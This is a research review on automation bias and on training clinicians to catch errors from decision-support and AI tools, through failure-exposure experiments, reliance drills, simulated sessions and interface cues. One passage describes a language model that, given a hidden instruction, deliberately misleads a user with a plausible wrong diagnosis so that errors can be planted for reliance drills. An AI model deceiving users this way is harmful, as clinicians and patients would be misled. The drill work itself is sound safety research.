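The finding about silence came from an exploratory analysis, which can easily turn up a pattern by chance. Bahner and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment around the opposite case, in which people practised with missed alarms. They predicted that this practice would make people more watchful while the aid was silent, but no more careful with its diagnoses.

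Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the instructions. In a four-hour session on the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute units with ten faults in total. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid announced and correctly diagnosed all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had detected the faults.

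The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, diagnosed the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It announced the fourteenth but gave the wrong diagnosis. The researchers counted an omission error if a student did not respond to a missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state.

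| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant data checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

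The practice had a large effect on the first unannounced fault. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students in the warning-only group and 2 of 11 in the practice group, so they seem to leave out two of the 23 participants. If the practice had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.009 by Fisher's exact test. This is stronger statistical evidence than the life-support experiment provides for commission errors, though it still comes from about 20 people.

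By the second unannounced fault, the difference had almost disappeared because the warning-only group had improved. Those students had now experienced a missed alarm too, and had apparently learned as much from it as the others had from two practice failures. The training therefore helped mainly with the first failure, which in a hospital, unlike in a simulation, involves a patient. Clinicians also cannot count on learning from it as quickly as the students did, since they may never find out that an alert should have sounded.

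Extra checking may explain the benefit, but the evidence is incomplete. The practice group opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent. However, students who caught the first unannounced fault had not checked significantly more than those who missed it. With so few students, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Practice may also have helped in other ways, such as by teaching students what an unannounced fault looks like in its early stages.

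The false diagnosis at the end misled 17 of the 23 students (about 74 percent), with almost no difference between the groups. By then, however, the warning-only students had also experienced two missed alarms, so both groups had been exposed to failures, which weakens the comparison. A better comparison is how thoroughly students checked the first nine diagnoses, before the aid had failed in the test. The researchers found no difference there either.

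The comparison was contaminated, but it still shows that most students followed the aid's false diagnosis even though they had all recently seen it miss two faults. Every earlier diagnosis they received had been correct, 19 in a row for the practice group and 21 for the others. Their experience had therefore given them good reason to watch for missing alarms, but not to doubt the diagnoses the aid gave.

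Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the false diagnosis opened an average of 89 percent of the relevant data, compared with 49 percent among those who later followed it. About 80 percent of the students who followed the false diagnosis had not opened everything they needed to refute it. The remaining 20 percent had opened all of it, so training that only increased checking would not have been enough for them.

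### How specific is the benefit?

The two experiments suggest that people learn to guard against the kind of failure they have practised. Trainees who had experienced false diagnoses checked diagnoses more, and those who had experienced missed alarms watched more when no alarm sounded, but neither kind of training improved the other behaviour. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of the machine and the ways each can fail. For prescribing software, the training would include at least a missing warning about a dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one.

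A later experiment tested people after a longer delay. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation. The automation was fully reliable for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and missed faults for the third. A week later, all participants faced both a missed fault and a misdiagnosis. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the automation misdiagnosed a fault, as expected from the Berlin results. The groups also differed in trust after training, but those differences disappeared during the test session.

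These experiments don't show how finely people divide a machine into separate functions. An alarm and a diagnosis are easy to tell apart. But practising with a drug interaction that the program missed might also make a physician more alert to a missed allergy, since the same program warns of both. If the benefit carries over, a few exercises could cover an entire prescribing system; otherwise, each type of alert would need its own. A language model would be especially hard to cover, because nobody could list all the ways it might fail.

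Specific distrust also has an advantage, because if one missed alarm made people distrust everything the machine did, they would start rejecting correct diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard the ability to trust one function more than another as a precondition for trusting a machine appropriately. However, they note that an earlier study by Muir and Moray found distrust spreading from one function to another.

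The two kinds of error also seemed to be separate in individuals, since students who made omission errors were no more likely than others to make a commission error. If this holds in larger groups, a hospital could not use a single exercise to identify which clinicians need training. Someone who notices every case of sepsis that the system fails to flag might still accept an incorrect automated ECG reading.

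### Is an explanation enough?

Exposing clinicians to failures takes an instructor, a simulation and the clinicians' time, while a warning takes a few minutes. Warnings alone did little in the Berlin experiments, where 80 percent of the students who had only been warned missed the first unannounced fault. But these warnings were mostly about the machine, telling students that it could fail and that they should check it.

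Skitka tested an explanation that also covered how people behave. The experiment used the same simulated flights as her comparison of students with and without an aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and each person or pair completed four flights. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false directives.

Before the flights, the researchers told one group that they could check the aid's directives and a second group that they must check them. They gave a third group the same instruction as the second, but first explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid them.

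| Instructions | False directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, with an explanation of the bias | 2.59 |

The explanation group followed about a third fewer false directives than the group with the mildest instructions, but still followed more than 40 percent of them. This reduction is another exception to the claim that instructions do not work. Telling students that they must check, without explaining why, did not significantly reduce the number of false directives they followed.

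Skitka reports that the explanation group did significantly better than both others, but her means and standard deviations clearly support only one of those differences. Assuming the three groups were the same size, the gap between 2.59 and 3.84 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap at least as large as the one between 2.59 and 3.31 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The smaller gap isolates the effect of the explanation, because both groups had been told that they must check. The experiment therefore shows that the explanation and the order to check worked in combination, but it is weak evidence that the explanation added much to the order.

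None of the instructions significantly affected omission errors, and the abstract of the published paper, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports the same split. The timing of the two errors may explain the difference. A false directive appears at a particular moment and can remind people of what they have just heard about checking. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen reminds them. They have to keep looking at the gauges throughout the flight, which depends more on habit than on knowledge. The students in Berlin who practised with missed alarms did look more often when there was no alarm, so practice may be particularly useful against omission errors.

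For commission errors, it is less clear that practice works better than explanation. The Berlin experiments compared practice with a plain warning, and Skitka compared an explanation with plainer instructions. To learn whether practice is worth its extra cost, researchers would have to give one group the explanation, another the practice and a third both, and then test all three on the same failures. An explanation is far easier for a hospital to provide, so it could be the better choice if it worked nearly as well.

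Any benefit from practising with failures would also have to last after the session ended. The students in Skitka's study began their flights after a short practice run, with the explanation fresh in their minds. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course.

### Reminders and second crew members

Two other remedies in Skitka's experiment had no detectable effect. One was an on-screen reminder, the word "Verify", which half of the participants saw with every directive from the aid, whether correct or false. The reminder therefore did not indicate when a check was needed, and participants may soon have stopped noticing it. A reminder that appeared only when the aid was uncertain might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

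The other measure was adding a second person. The pairs in Skitka's experiment made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone, so the two members of a pair were evidently not acting as independent checks. If two people each miss 30 percent of unannounced events independently, both will miss the same event only 9 percent of the time.

Skitka discusses research on "social loafing", people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In one study she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Each may have assumed that somebody else was watching. If a physician already relies on the software to catch errors, adding a colleague could make her check even less carefully.

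However, the experiment tested the second crew member under difficult conditions. The co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the flight, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. They also had no training in how to divide the monitoring or challenge the pilot. Airlines teach both, through crew resource management and exercises in which one pilot makes deliberate errors. Skitka's result shows that adding an untrained, busy partner does not help much, but the experiment did not test a trained one.

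According to Skitka, automation bias also remained a problem in a parallel study at NASA Ames, which used real pilots in two-person crews. The study had no pilots working alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much, if at all, a second pilot reduces errors.

### What carries over to pilots and physicians?

The experiments on practice and instruction described here mostly tested students. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students resemble the operators who would supervise such a system, and their participants received several hours of training. But the simulation was new to them, and they had no established working habits for the practice to change. A physician with 15 years' experience has such habits and much more knowledge to draw on when advice looks wrong.

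Experienced professionals still need training. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used aids to deal with ice forming on the wings or tail in flight. Correct advice improved their decisions, but inaccurate advice made them perform worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice was wrong. Performance fell further with an aid that recommended what to do than with one that only identified the type of icing. Because the experiment compared types of aid, it cannot show whether pilots who had practised with false advice would have resisted it.

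The students also had clearer evidence than physicians usually have, so a student who checked properly could be certain that the aid was wrong. Practice might make physicians check more often without making them better at interpreting what they find. In that case, training would also have to improve their medical judgment.

The effect of training would also have to last longer in a clinic than it did in these experiments. In the missed-alarm experiment, students practised and were tested on the same day. In the life-support experiment, at most 20 correct diagnoses came between an early failure and the final one. A physician who sees 20 software outputs a day would reach that number in one shift. If the software is wrong once in 200 outputs, she would meet an error about every ten working days and might not recognise it. The students' checking did not decline over 20 correct diagnoses, but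 this does not show that it would continue over 200, or over a year of them. The experiment with a week's delay goes slightly further, but its participants did not use the simulation during that week.

Failures were also very frequent in the experiments. In the missed-alarm study, the aid failed on 2 of 10 faults in the practice group's training and on 3 of 14 in the test. Frequent failures give trainees more practice in a short session, and here they resembled the conditions the students were about to face in the test. Clinicians, however, would go from a session full of failures to a hospital where failures are much rarer. They could conclude that the simulator's software was unusually bad and trust the real version as before, or they could remain suspicious at work and reject good advice.

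Bahner and colleagues did not report whether practice made students reject correct diagnoses. The risk was probably small in a simulation where students could always verify a diagnosis from the readings, but it would be greater in medicine. Because most advice is correct, even slightly more wariness of correct advice could cancel out the benefit of the training. A trial of failure exposure for physicians would need to test them with plenty of correct advice and count how often they rejected it.

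All the participants also knew that the aid might fail, and they worked under observation in a laboratory. This probably made them more careful than they would be late on a routine shift, as it does pilots in a simulator. But the warning-only groups were observed too and did worse, so observation alone cannot explain the benefit of practice. The difference between trained and untrained people could be smaller at work if the training wears off, or larger if untrained clinicians are more complacent there than in a laboratory.

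Aviation's safety record cannot establish whether practising with failures reduces over-reliance. Flying became much safer during the decades in which airlines expanded simulator training, but over the same period engines became more reliable, and aircraft gained better navigation and systems that warn of terrain and other traffic. Regulators also tend to impose training rules on a whole industry at once, as the FAA did with stall training, so there is no comparable group of airlines without the training. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a substantial benefit from one type of exercise would be hard to detect.

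Practising with failures is only a small part of pilots' simulator training, so it may deserve little of the credit even if the training as a whole deserves much of it. The best evidence for practising with a machine's errors therefore comes from a few small laboratory experiments, and a hospital that adopted the method would be testing it on clinicians largely for the first time.

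## What would simulator training for physicians who use AI look like?

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing clinicians who have practised with failing AI software to those who haven't. The most detailed proposals for such practice come from Ong and colleagues, the team of eye doctors and Lufthansa safety specialists, and from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). Neither paper has data on whether the training works. But medicine has long simulated other emergencies, and one research group has put physicians in a simulated ward with an AI system that gave dangerous advice.

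### Proposals from eye doctors and an airline

Ong and colleagues want physicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot", with the physician in command. They propose simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians can practise deciding when to override it. Some cataract surgeons already hold similar drills for vitreous loss, a complication in which the gel inside the eye escapes during an operation. Hospitals often run these drills ad hoc, though, whereas airlines have to schedule simulator sessions.

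They also suggest "surprise breaks", in which a hospital switches the AI off to see whether staff can still work safely. This would test for lost skills, but physicians would practise only working without the AI, not questioning its advice. People mostly learn to guard against the kind of failure they have practised, so a hospital that relied on surprise breaks would leave its staff unprepared for wrong advice.

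After a simulation, clinicians would discuss the decisions they made with the AI's support. Ong and colleagues compare these debriefs to the checks that pilots make at fixed points along a route.

The remaining proposals concern ordinary work. Physicians would handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and the hospital would use the results as a benchmark to detect any decline. Few physicians outside surgery have their accuracy measured after passing their specialty exams. An exception is Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the retinal images.

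Benchmarking suits image grading because graders see many similar images. By the usual statistical standards, a hospital would need about 200 unaided cases before and 200 after to detect a fall in one person's accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. A grader could finish that many fairly quickly, but a physician on a general ward might take years because the cases differ widely and often have no agreed answer.

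Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, though a hospital would have to look separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

### Planting errors during ordinary work

In a **reliance drill**, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice and checks whether the user catches it. Hunter and colleagues compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

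An investigator can write the mistake by hand or have a language model produce it. In one example, a model was asked which heart condition causes wide splitting of the second heart sound. It usually gave the right answer, atrial septal defect (a hole between the heart's upper chambers). With a hidden instruction to mislead the user convincingly, it answered aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) and gave a plausible reason.

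One proposed drill is for physicians who edit AI-drafted replies to patients' emails. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important error. The system would block outgoing messages during the drill so the error could not reach a patient, and physicians could suspend drills when a reply was urgent. A physician who tried to send the faulty draft would learn of the mistake immediately. Physicians who kept failing might have to take a course, and if many failed, the hospital could redesign the work or remove the AI.

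Planting errors in the drafts physicians review at work is more realistic than simulator training. Physicians in a simulator know that something will go wrong, but a physician answering her twentieth email of the day probably doesn't expect an error. However, realistic drills are rare. At 20 drafts a day, she would meet a planted error once every 50 working days, or four or five times a year, which is very little practice and too few tests to judge her individually. Across 100 physicians, the hospital would still get more than 400 tests a year, enough to show whether staff were becoming less careful.

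A physician can also fail a drill for more than one reason. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. But a physician who accepts the aortic stenosis answer may not know what causes a split heart sound. In that case she needs a cardiology lesson, and a warning about AI would not help much.

Drills could also have side effects. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, or turn to chatbots that the hospital does not monitor. They might also assume that any serious error is a test and that the system will block it. If an organisation cannot be sure of stopping a drill before it does harm, Hunter and colleagues recommend a separate training environment. This advice would rule out live drills in much of emergency medicine.

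A proposed trial could test whether simulator training reduces automation bias. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another with AI advice, and a third with the same advice plus one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. If the third group then followed fewer wrong suggestions without scoring worse overall, the training would have helped. The trial would not show whether the effect lasted beyond that hour.

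*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, also recommends simulation with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a "diagnostic time-out" when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The review did not test this recommendation either.

### What medicine already rehearses

Anaesthesia has borrowed most directly from the airlines. *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* describes how Howard and colleagues adapted crew resource management into a course called Anesthesia Crisis Resource Management. Trainees had lessons, then dealt with a simulated crisis in a real operating room while instructors watched from another room. Afterwards, they reviewed a video of the session together.

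Simulator training for physicians is common but uneven. In its *Guidance for simulation-based education in anaesthesia training*, Britain's Royal College of Anaesthetists recommends regular simulation of critical incidents throughout training, and for trainees returning after a long absence. *Simulation-based medical education for Ambulance Jet and Helicopter Emergency Medical Services* describes a mandatory programme to which Swiss Air Rescue invites its emergency physicians and pilots at least once a year. But *Integration of simulation-based education in anaesthesiology specialist training* (Savoldelli, Burlacu and colleagues, 2024) reports that many countries have introduced simulation only partially or poorly.

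There is good evidence that simulation teaches skills. *Simulation-based training in anaesthesiology* (Lorello, Cook and colleagues, 2014) combined 77 studies with 6,066 participants. Compared with no training, simulation improved most outcomes by 0.60 to 1.05 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. Comparing simulation with other teaching, such as lectures, is a fairer test, and its advantage in skills was smaller in that comparison, at 0.42 standard deviations.

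The evidence that patients benefit is much weaker. Lorello and colleagues found an effect on patients of −0.39, favouring no training over simulation. Simulation probably does not harm patients, since few studies measure patient outcomes and a few odd results could explain the negative average. But the review does not show a benefit either. A summary in NEJM Clinician describes similar results for airway management training. Across 76 studies, simulation improved knowledge and skills compared with no training, but not clinical behaviour or patient outcomes.

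Training in teamwork during a crisis may do better. Fung and colleagues reviewed 12 studies, one of which found better teamwork in the workplace and two of which found lasting reductions in harm to patients.

All of these courses prepare people for obvious emergencies, such as a patient who stops breathing. A trainee then has to remember what to do and do it quickly. When software gives wrong advice, the difficulty is noticing the problem, so the results for crisis training may not apply to training physicians who use AI.

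### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care ward

The closest existing experiment is *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), by Paul Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London. It studied behaviour and did not train anyone, but it shows how a training session could work.

Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the physician chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, with four kinds of explanation. The physician could revise their doses, ask for a senior colleague's opinion, and say whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

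The researchers had written all the advice. Each physician received six recommendations. Four were safe, including the first, which helped to establish trust. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For example, the AI recommended a large increase in the vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

| Physician's response | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
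|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did at least one of these | 36% to 65% | 92% |

(The range for safe advice is a calculation from the two figures above it.)

According to the abstract, 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice and 29 percent rejected safe advice. However, only the 92 percent figure includes physicians who just asked for a second opinion. Without them, 83 percent rejected unsafe advice, compared with 29 percent who rejected safe advice.

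Even so, these physicians did far better than the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings. The task was probably easier, because the doses were extreme and the physicians had just chosen doses themselves. They had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, on new patients.

The 29 percent is harder to interpret because nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own initial doses varied widely. A physician who stopped "safe" advice may have had a good reason, so we can't count all of these cases as under-reliance. A training session that scores physicians on how they respond to correct advice needs cases where experts agree on the answer.

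The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers obtained usable data from 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation. Physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. According to the main study, they also did not go back to the chart or the monitor.

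They seem to have rejected the unsafe doses because the numbers looked wrong, without investigating further. That works when an overdose is obvious. To catch a subtler error, the physician would have to go back to the patient's data, a habit that training could try to build.

The experiment also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. But junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior physicians. Asking for help may have protected the juniors, which is a reason to include it in the exercise.

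### One session in detail

The following session is an invented example based on these studies and on airline practice, and no hospital is known to run it. A physician works a simulated evening shift for two and a half hours, using an ordinary hospital computer with a copy of her hospital's software. The software reads ECGs, checks prescriptions, raises sepsis alerts and answers typed questions through a language model. An instructor can replace any of its output.

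Most of this needs no expensive equipment. A pilot's simulator has to imitate an aircraft, but a physician can read advice on a screen in training just as they do at work. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students on a website that gave a short description of each patient and had a working X-ray viewer. They argue that a simulation only has to reproduce the essentials of the decision, if clinical experts have checked the cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests that language models can draft such cases cheaply, which would help a hospital that needed new ones every few months.

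The instructor says that the software can be wrong, but not when or how often. The physician then sees 16 patients in about an hour and a half.

| Number of cases | What the software does | What the physician should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gives right advice | Make a suitable check and act on it |
| 2 | Gives wrong advice | Reject it and use other evidence |
| 2 | Misses a danger | Find the danger without a prompt |
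| 2 | Is unavailable | Manage the patient without it |

The software's advice is correct for the first five patients, which gives the physician some reason to relax. In three of the ten cases where the advice is correct, it contradicts what most physicians would think at first. Without cases like these, she could do well by ignoring the software and trusting her first impression.

The sixth patient has an irregular pulse, and the software reports atrial fibrillation. But the tracing shows ordinary heartbeats with some extra ones, each preceded by a small wave that would be absent in atrial fibrillation. An instructor playing the nurse says the software is usually right about this. If the physician accepts the reading, she may start an anticoagulant that the patient does not need.

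The ninth patient has a urinary infection, and the physician prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim. A clinic letter in the record mentions that the patient takes methotrexate for arthritis, and taking the two drugs together can dangerously suppress the bone marrow. The software shows no alert because nobody entered the methotrexate in the medication list.

For the next two patients, the screen shows that decision support is unavailable. The physician has to read an ECG and check a prescription herself, and the instructor notes whether she slows down sensibly or skips the checks that the software normally does.

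The thirteenth patient has sudden chest pain. The physician asks the language model, which suggests a heart attack and recommends a blood thinner. It cites a genuine guideline that supports this treatment for heart attacks, but the guideline isn't evidence that this patient is having one. The nurse's notes record very different blood pressures in the two arms, which points towards a tear in the aorta, for which a blood thinner could be disastrous.

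The fifteenth patient is a mannequin simulating a man who is developing sepsis. He takes a beta blocker that keeps his heart rate down, so his risk score stays low and the alert never sounds. While the physician is dealing with another patient, the mannequin's breathing gets faster and the nurse mentions that he seems confused.

The debrief takes 45 minutes. As in airline debriefs, the physician assesses herself first. The instructor then replays parts of the screen recording to find out how she made each mistake. If she never opened the ECG tracing, she needs a habit of checking. If she opened it and missed the small waves, she needs practice in reading ECGs, or in looking for evidence against the software's answer. If she saw them and deferred to the software and the nurse, she needs to rehearse disagreeing. The recording may be more useful for diagnosing mistakes than for teaching. In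 the review by Lorello and colleagues, the three studies that compared debriefs using one source of information with debriefs using several found almost no difference in skills.

The instructor also goes over any correct advice she rejected and tells her how often the hospital's real software is wrong. In the session, the software failed in 4 of the 14 cases where it was available. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which trust collapsed after people saw errors, even though the software was performing as well as expected. A physician who left believing that more than a quarter of all advice was wrong could be worse off than before the training.

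She therefore gets two scores, one for the four planted errors and one for the ten cases with right advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* separates the two in a similar way. A test that counted only planted errors could rank the less accurate physician higher. Suppose one physician catches all four errors but makes the wrong decision in four of the other ten cases, while a colleague catches only two errors but gets the other ten cases right. If the hospital's software is wrong once in 20 cases and both physicians perform the same way at work, the first will get 620 of every 1,000 cases right and the second 975.

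*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research by Cabitza and colleagues on AI second opinions, which found that rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting wrong advice and did more harm.

If many physicians took part, the hospital could also measure how much harm the wrong advice does. It would prepare three versions of each case, with right advice, wrong advice and no advice, and assign them at random, as Lyell and colleagues did.

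### How many errors does a fair test need?

A hospital might use the session as an exam, with a pass mark of three errors out of four. A physician who catches half of all errors has a 4 in 16 chance of catching exactly three and a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four, so she passes 31 percent of the time. A physician who catches 90 percent of errors passes 95 percent of the time.

The test rarely fails careful physicians, but it passes far too many who miss half of all errors. If a hospital had equal numbers of each, the careless physicians would make up a quarter of those who passed.

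More planted errors would separate them better. In the table, the pass mark stays at three quarters and each error is assumed to be equally hard to catch. The last two columns show how long the test would take if only one case in ten contained an error and each patient took 5.4 minutes, the average that Nagendran and colleagues recorded.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Catches half: passes | Catches 90%: passes | Cases needed | Hours |
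|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 95% | 40 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 14% | 96% | 80 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 9 | 7% | 97% | 120 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 99% | 200 | 18 |

With 20 errors, the test works well but takes 18 hours. The hospital could shorten it by making errors more common, but then physicians would be on their guard, and the test would no longer measure how they behave with software that is nearly always right. If the real software is wrong once in 100 cases, even a test with four errors would need 400 cases to be realistic.

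Adding up a physician's results over several sessions helps a little. Two sessions a year would test each physician on eight errors, though the early results would become out of date if the training worked. The scores are more useful for judging the group. Fifty physicians who each face four errors provide 200 results, enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The margin is slightly wider in practice because one person's results tend to be similar. The hospital could then see which errors most people miss and whether the next year's group does better.

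For the individual physician, the session makes more sense as practice without a pass mark. Four errors are enough to show an instructor how the physician checks the AI's output, but too few to justify taking her off duty, as an airline does with a pilot who falls below the required standard.

### How far does the comparison with pilots hold?

Pilots may use an automatic landing system only within its published limits. The nearest medical equivalent that Ong and colleagues mention is closed-loop anaesthesia, in which a system adjusts drug doses automatically. The anaesthetist has to know the system's operating limits and take over when the patient's readings leave the expected range. An instructor can build an exercise around such a limit.

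A language model will attempt almost any question, and Ong and colleagues consider it unresolved whether engineers can give such models clear boundaries. A hospital could set its own limits, for instance by allowing the model to suggest diagnoses but not doses, and physicians could practice working within them. But a physician who followed these rules still wouldn't know whether the model was reliable on a given question, so she would also need practice in checking the answers that the rules allow.

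Physicians also get slower feedback than pilots. When an autopilot fails to level off, the altimeter shows the mistake within seconds. The patient with the false ECG reading may take an anticoagulant for months before he bleeds, if he ever does, and the physician who prescribed it may never hear of it. A simulator is therefore more valuable in medicine than in aviation, because it may be the only place where she finds out that she followed wrong advice. Ordinary work will also do little to reinforce the lesson, so she may need to repeat the training more often than a pilot.

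Feedback is also less certain in a medical simulator than in a flight simulator. A flight simulator can record whether a pilot held the assigned altitude, but experts can disagree about a diagnosis or a dose. The Imperial team had specialists check its scenarios in advance and still acknowledged that others could dispute what counted as unsafe. If a session contains only cases with clear answers, physicians will get no practice with ambiguous ones, where it is easiest to explain away evidence against the software.

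A full-flight simulator copies one type of aircraft, which changes slowly, and airline pilots usually fly one type at a time. A hospital may use dozens of AI tools from different companies, and an update can remove one fault and introduce another, so cases based on last year's errors could teach physicians to look for errors the software no longer makes. The hospital could rerun its cases after each update and replace those the software now gets right, preferably with cases based on errors that staff have reported.

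Even then, no course could cover every tool. But in the laboratory, practice helped mainly with the kind of failure practised, which suggests that general lessons about AI will not be enough. A reasonable compromise is to organise the cases by type of output, though language models fit this scheme least well. Checking an ECG reading against the tracing is much the same task whichever company made the software, and so is looking for a drug interaction when no alert has appeared.

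Airline pilots also train in crews and learn to challenge each other. An intensive care physician has nurses and colleagues nearby, so her hospital could train them together. Many other physicians see patients alone, and the software may be their only second opinion before the patient leaves.

A second person is not a reliable safeguard. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, and the nurse in the Imperial study talked two physicians into accepting dangerous advice. For a physician who works alone, the session could include a telephone. She would have to decide when to call a specialist or a pharmacist and how to describe her disagreement with the software without presenting its answer as settled. The instructor could answer as a busy colleague who says the software is probably right.

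## Can changes to the tool or the workflow do what training cannot?

A physician who sees 20 software outputs a day and trains in a simulator twice a year will see about 2,200 outputs between sessions. Nearly all will be right, and each correct one will make checking the next seem less worthwhile. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians who review AI output may become less vigilant when errors are rare. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

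Knowing about the risk does not prevent these lapses, and planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. A change to the software or the order of work has the advantage of applying to every case, including the last one of a night shift.

However, most such safeguards can only prompt a physician to think again. If a red warning appears beside a diagnosis of heart attack, she still has to work out for herself that the patient has a torn aorta. Changing the tool may therefore compensate for a lapse of attention but not for a lack of medical knowledge.

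### A traffic light for the model's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a safeguard of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. Seventy-two physicians, all trained to use language models, worked through six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with two cues.

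The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and the software averaged their answers. The trial's registration gives the rules for the colours:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
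- Orange means that it is above the benchmark but below 100 percent.
- Green means that all three models are 100 percent confident. The usual safety warnings stay on the screen even then.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90 percent. Ratings of 95, 90 and 70 average 85, so the light is red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 75 average about 92, so the light is orange, and the physician cannot tell from it that one model's rating was far below the other two.

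Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That range runs from a gain that would hardly matter to one about as large as the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, although that trial used an older version of ChatGPT.

The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light probably did more, because a user can't tell from an average accuracy whether the aid is right in a particular case. Skitka's students underestimated how reliable their aid was and still followed most of its false directives.

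The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with right and wrong advice. Suppose the cues raised scores by 17.2 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 2 points when it was right, because some physicians became too suspicious. The average gain over the six cases would still be 7.6 points, but if the advice were wrong in only one of 20 cases, the same cues would lower the average score by about one point. A hospital would need to know both effects before buying such a system.

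### When the light is wrong

A physician who learns that a red light marks unreliable advice has a reason to relax when the light is not red. She could then stop checking the advice because she trusts the rating, which would add a second layer of automation bias.

Suppose a physician follows 50 of every 100 wrong recommendations without the traffic light. With the light, she follows 20 percent of the wrong recommendations marked red and 90 percent of the others. If the light marks 80 of the 100 red, she follows 16 of those and 18 of the remaining 20, for a total of 34. She makes fewer errors overall, but she makes 18 errors on the 20 that the light missed, where she would have made about 10 without it. If the light marks only 40 of the 100 red, she follows 62 wrong recommendations, which is more than she would without it. On these figures, the light reduces her total errors only if it marks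 more than about 57 percent of the wrong recommendations red.

Qazi's trial may overstate how many errors the light would catch in practice. In the registered design, one of the three models that rate the advice is GPT-5.1, which also wrote it. GPT-5.1 probably would not have written the errors that researchers planted, so it has a fair chance of rating them low. It is more likely to approve mistakes it made itself. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies but may make some of the same mistakes. A better test would collect errors that ChatGPT made by itself and count how many turned the light red.

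*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* provides evidence that physicians can trust a misleading signal. Physicians in the study gave up right answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong answer. Unlike a citation, which a physician can read and judge, a coloured light gives her no reasons.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

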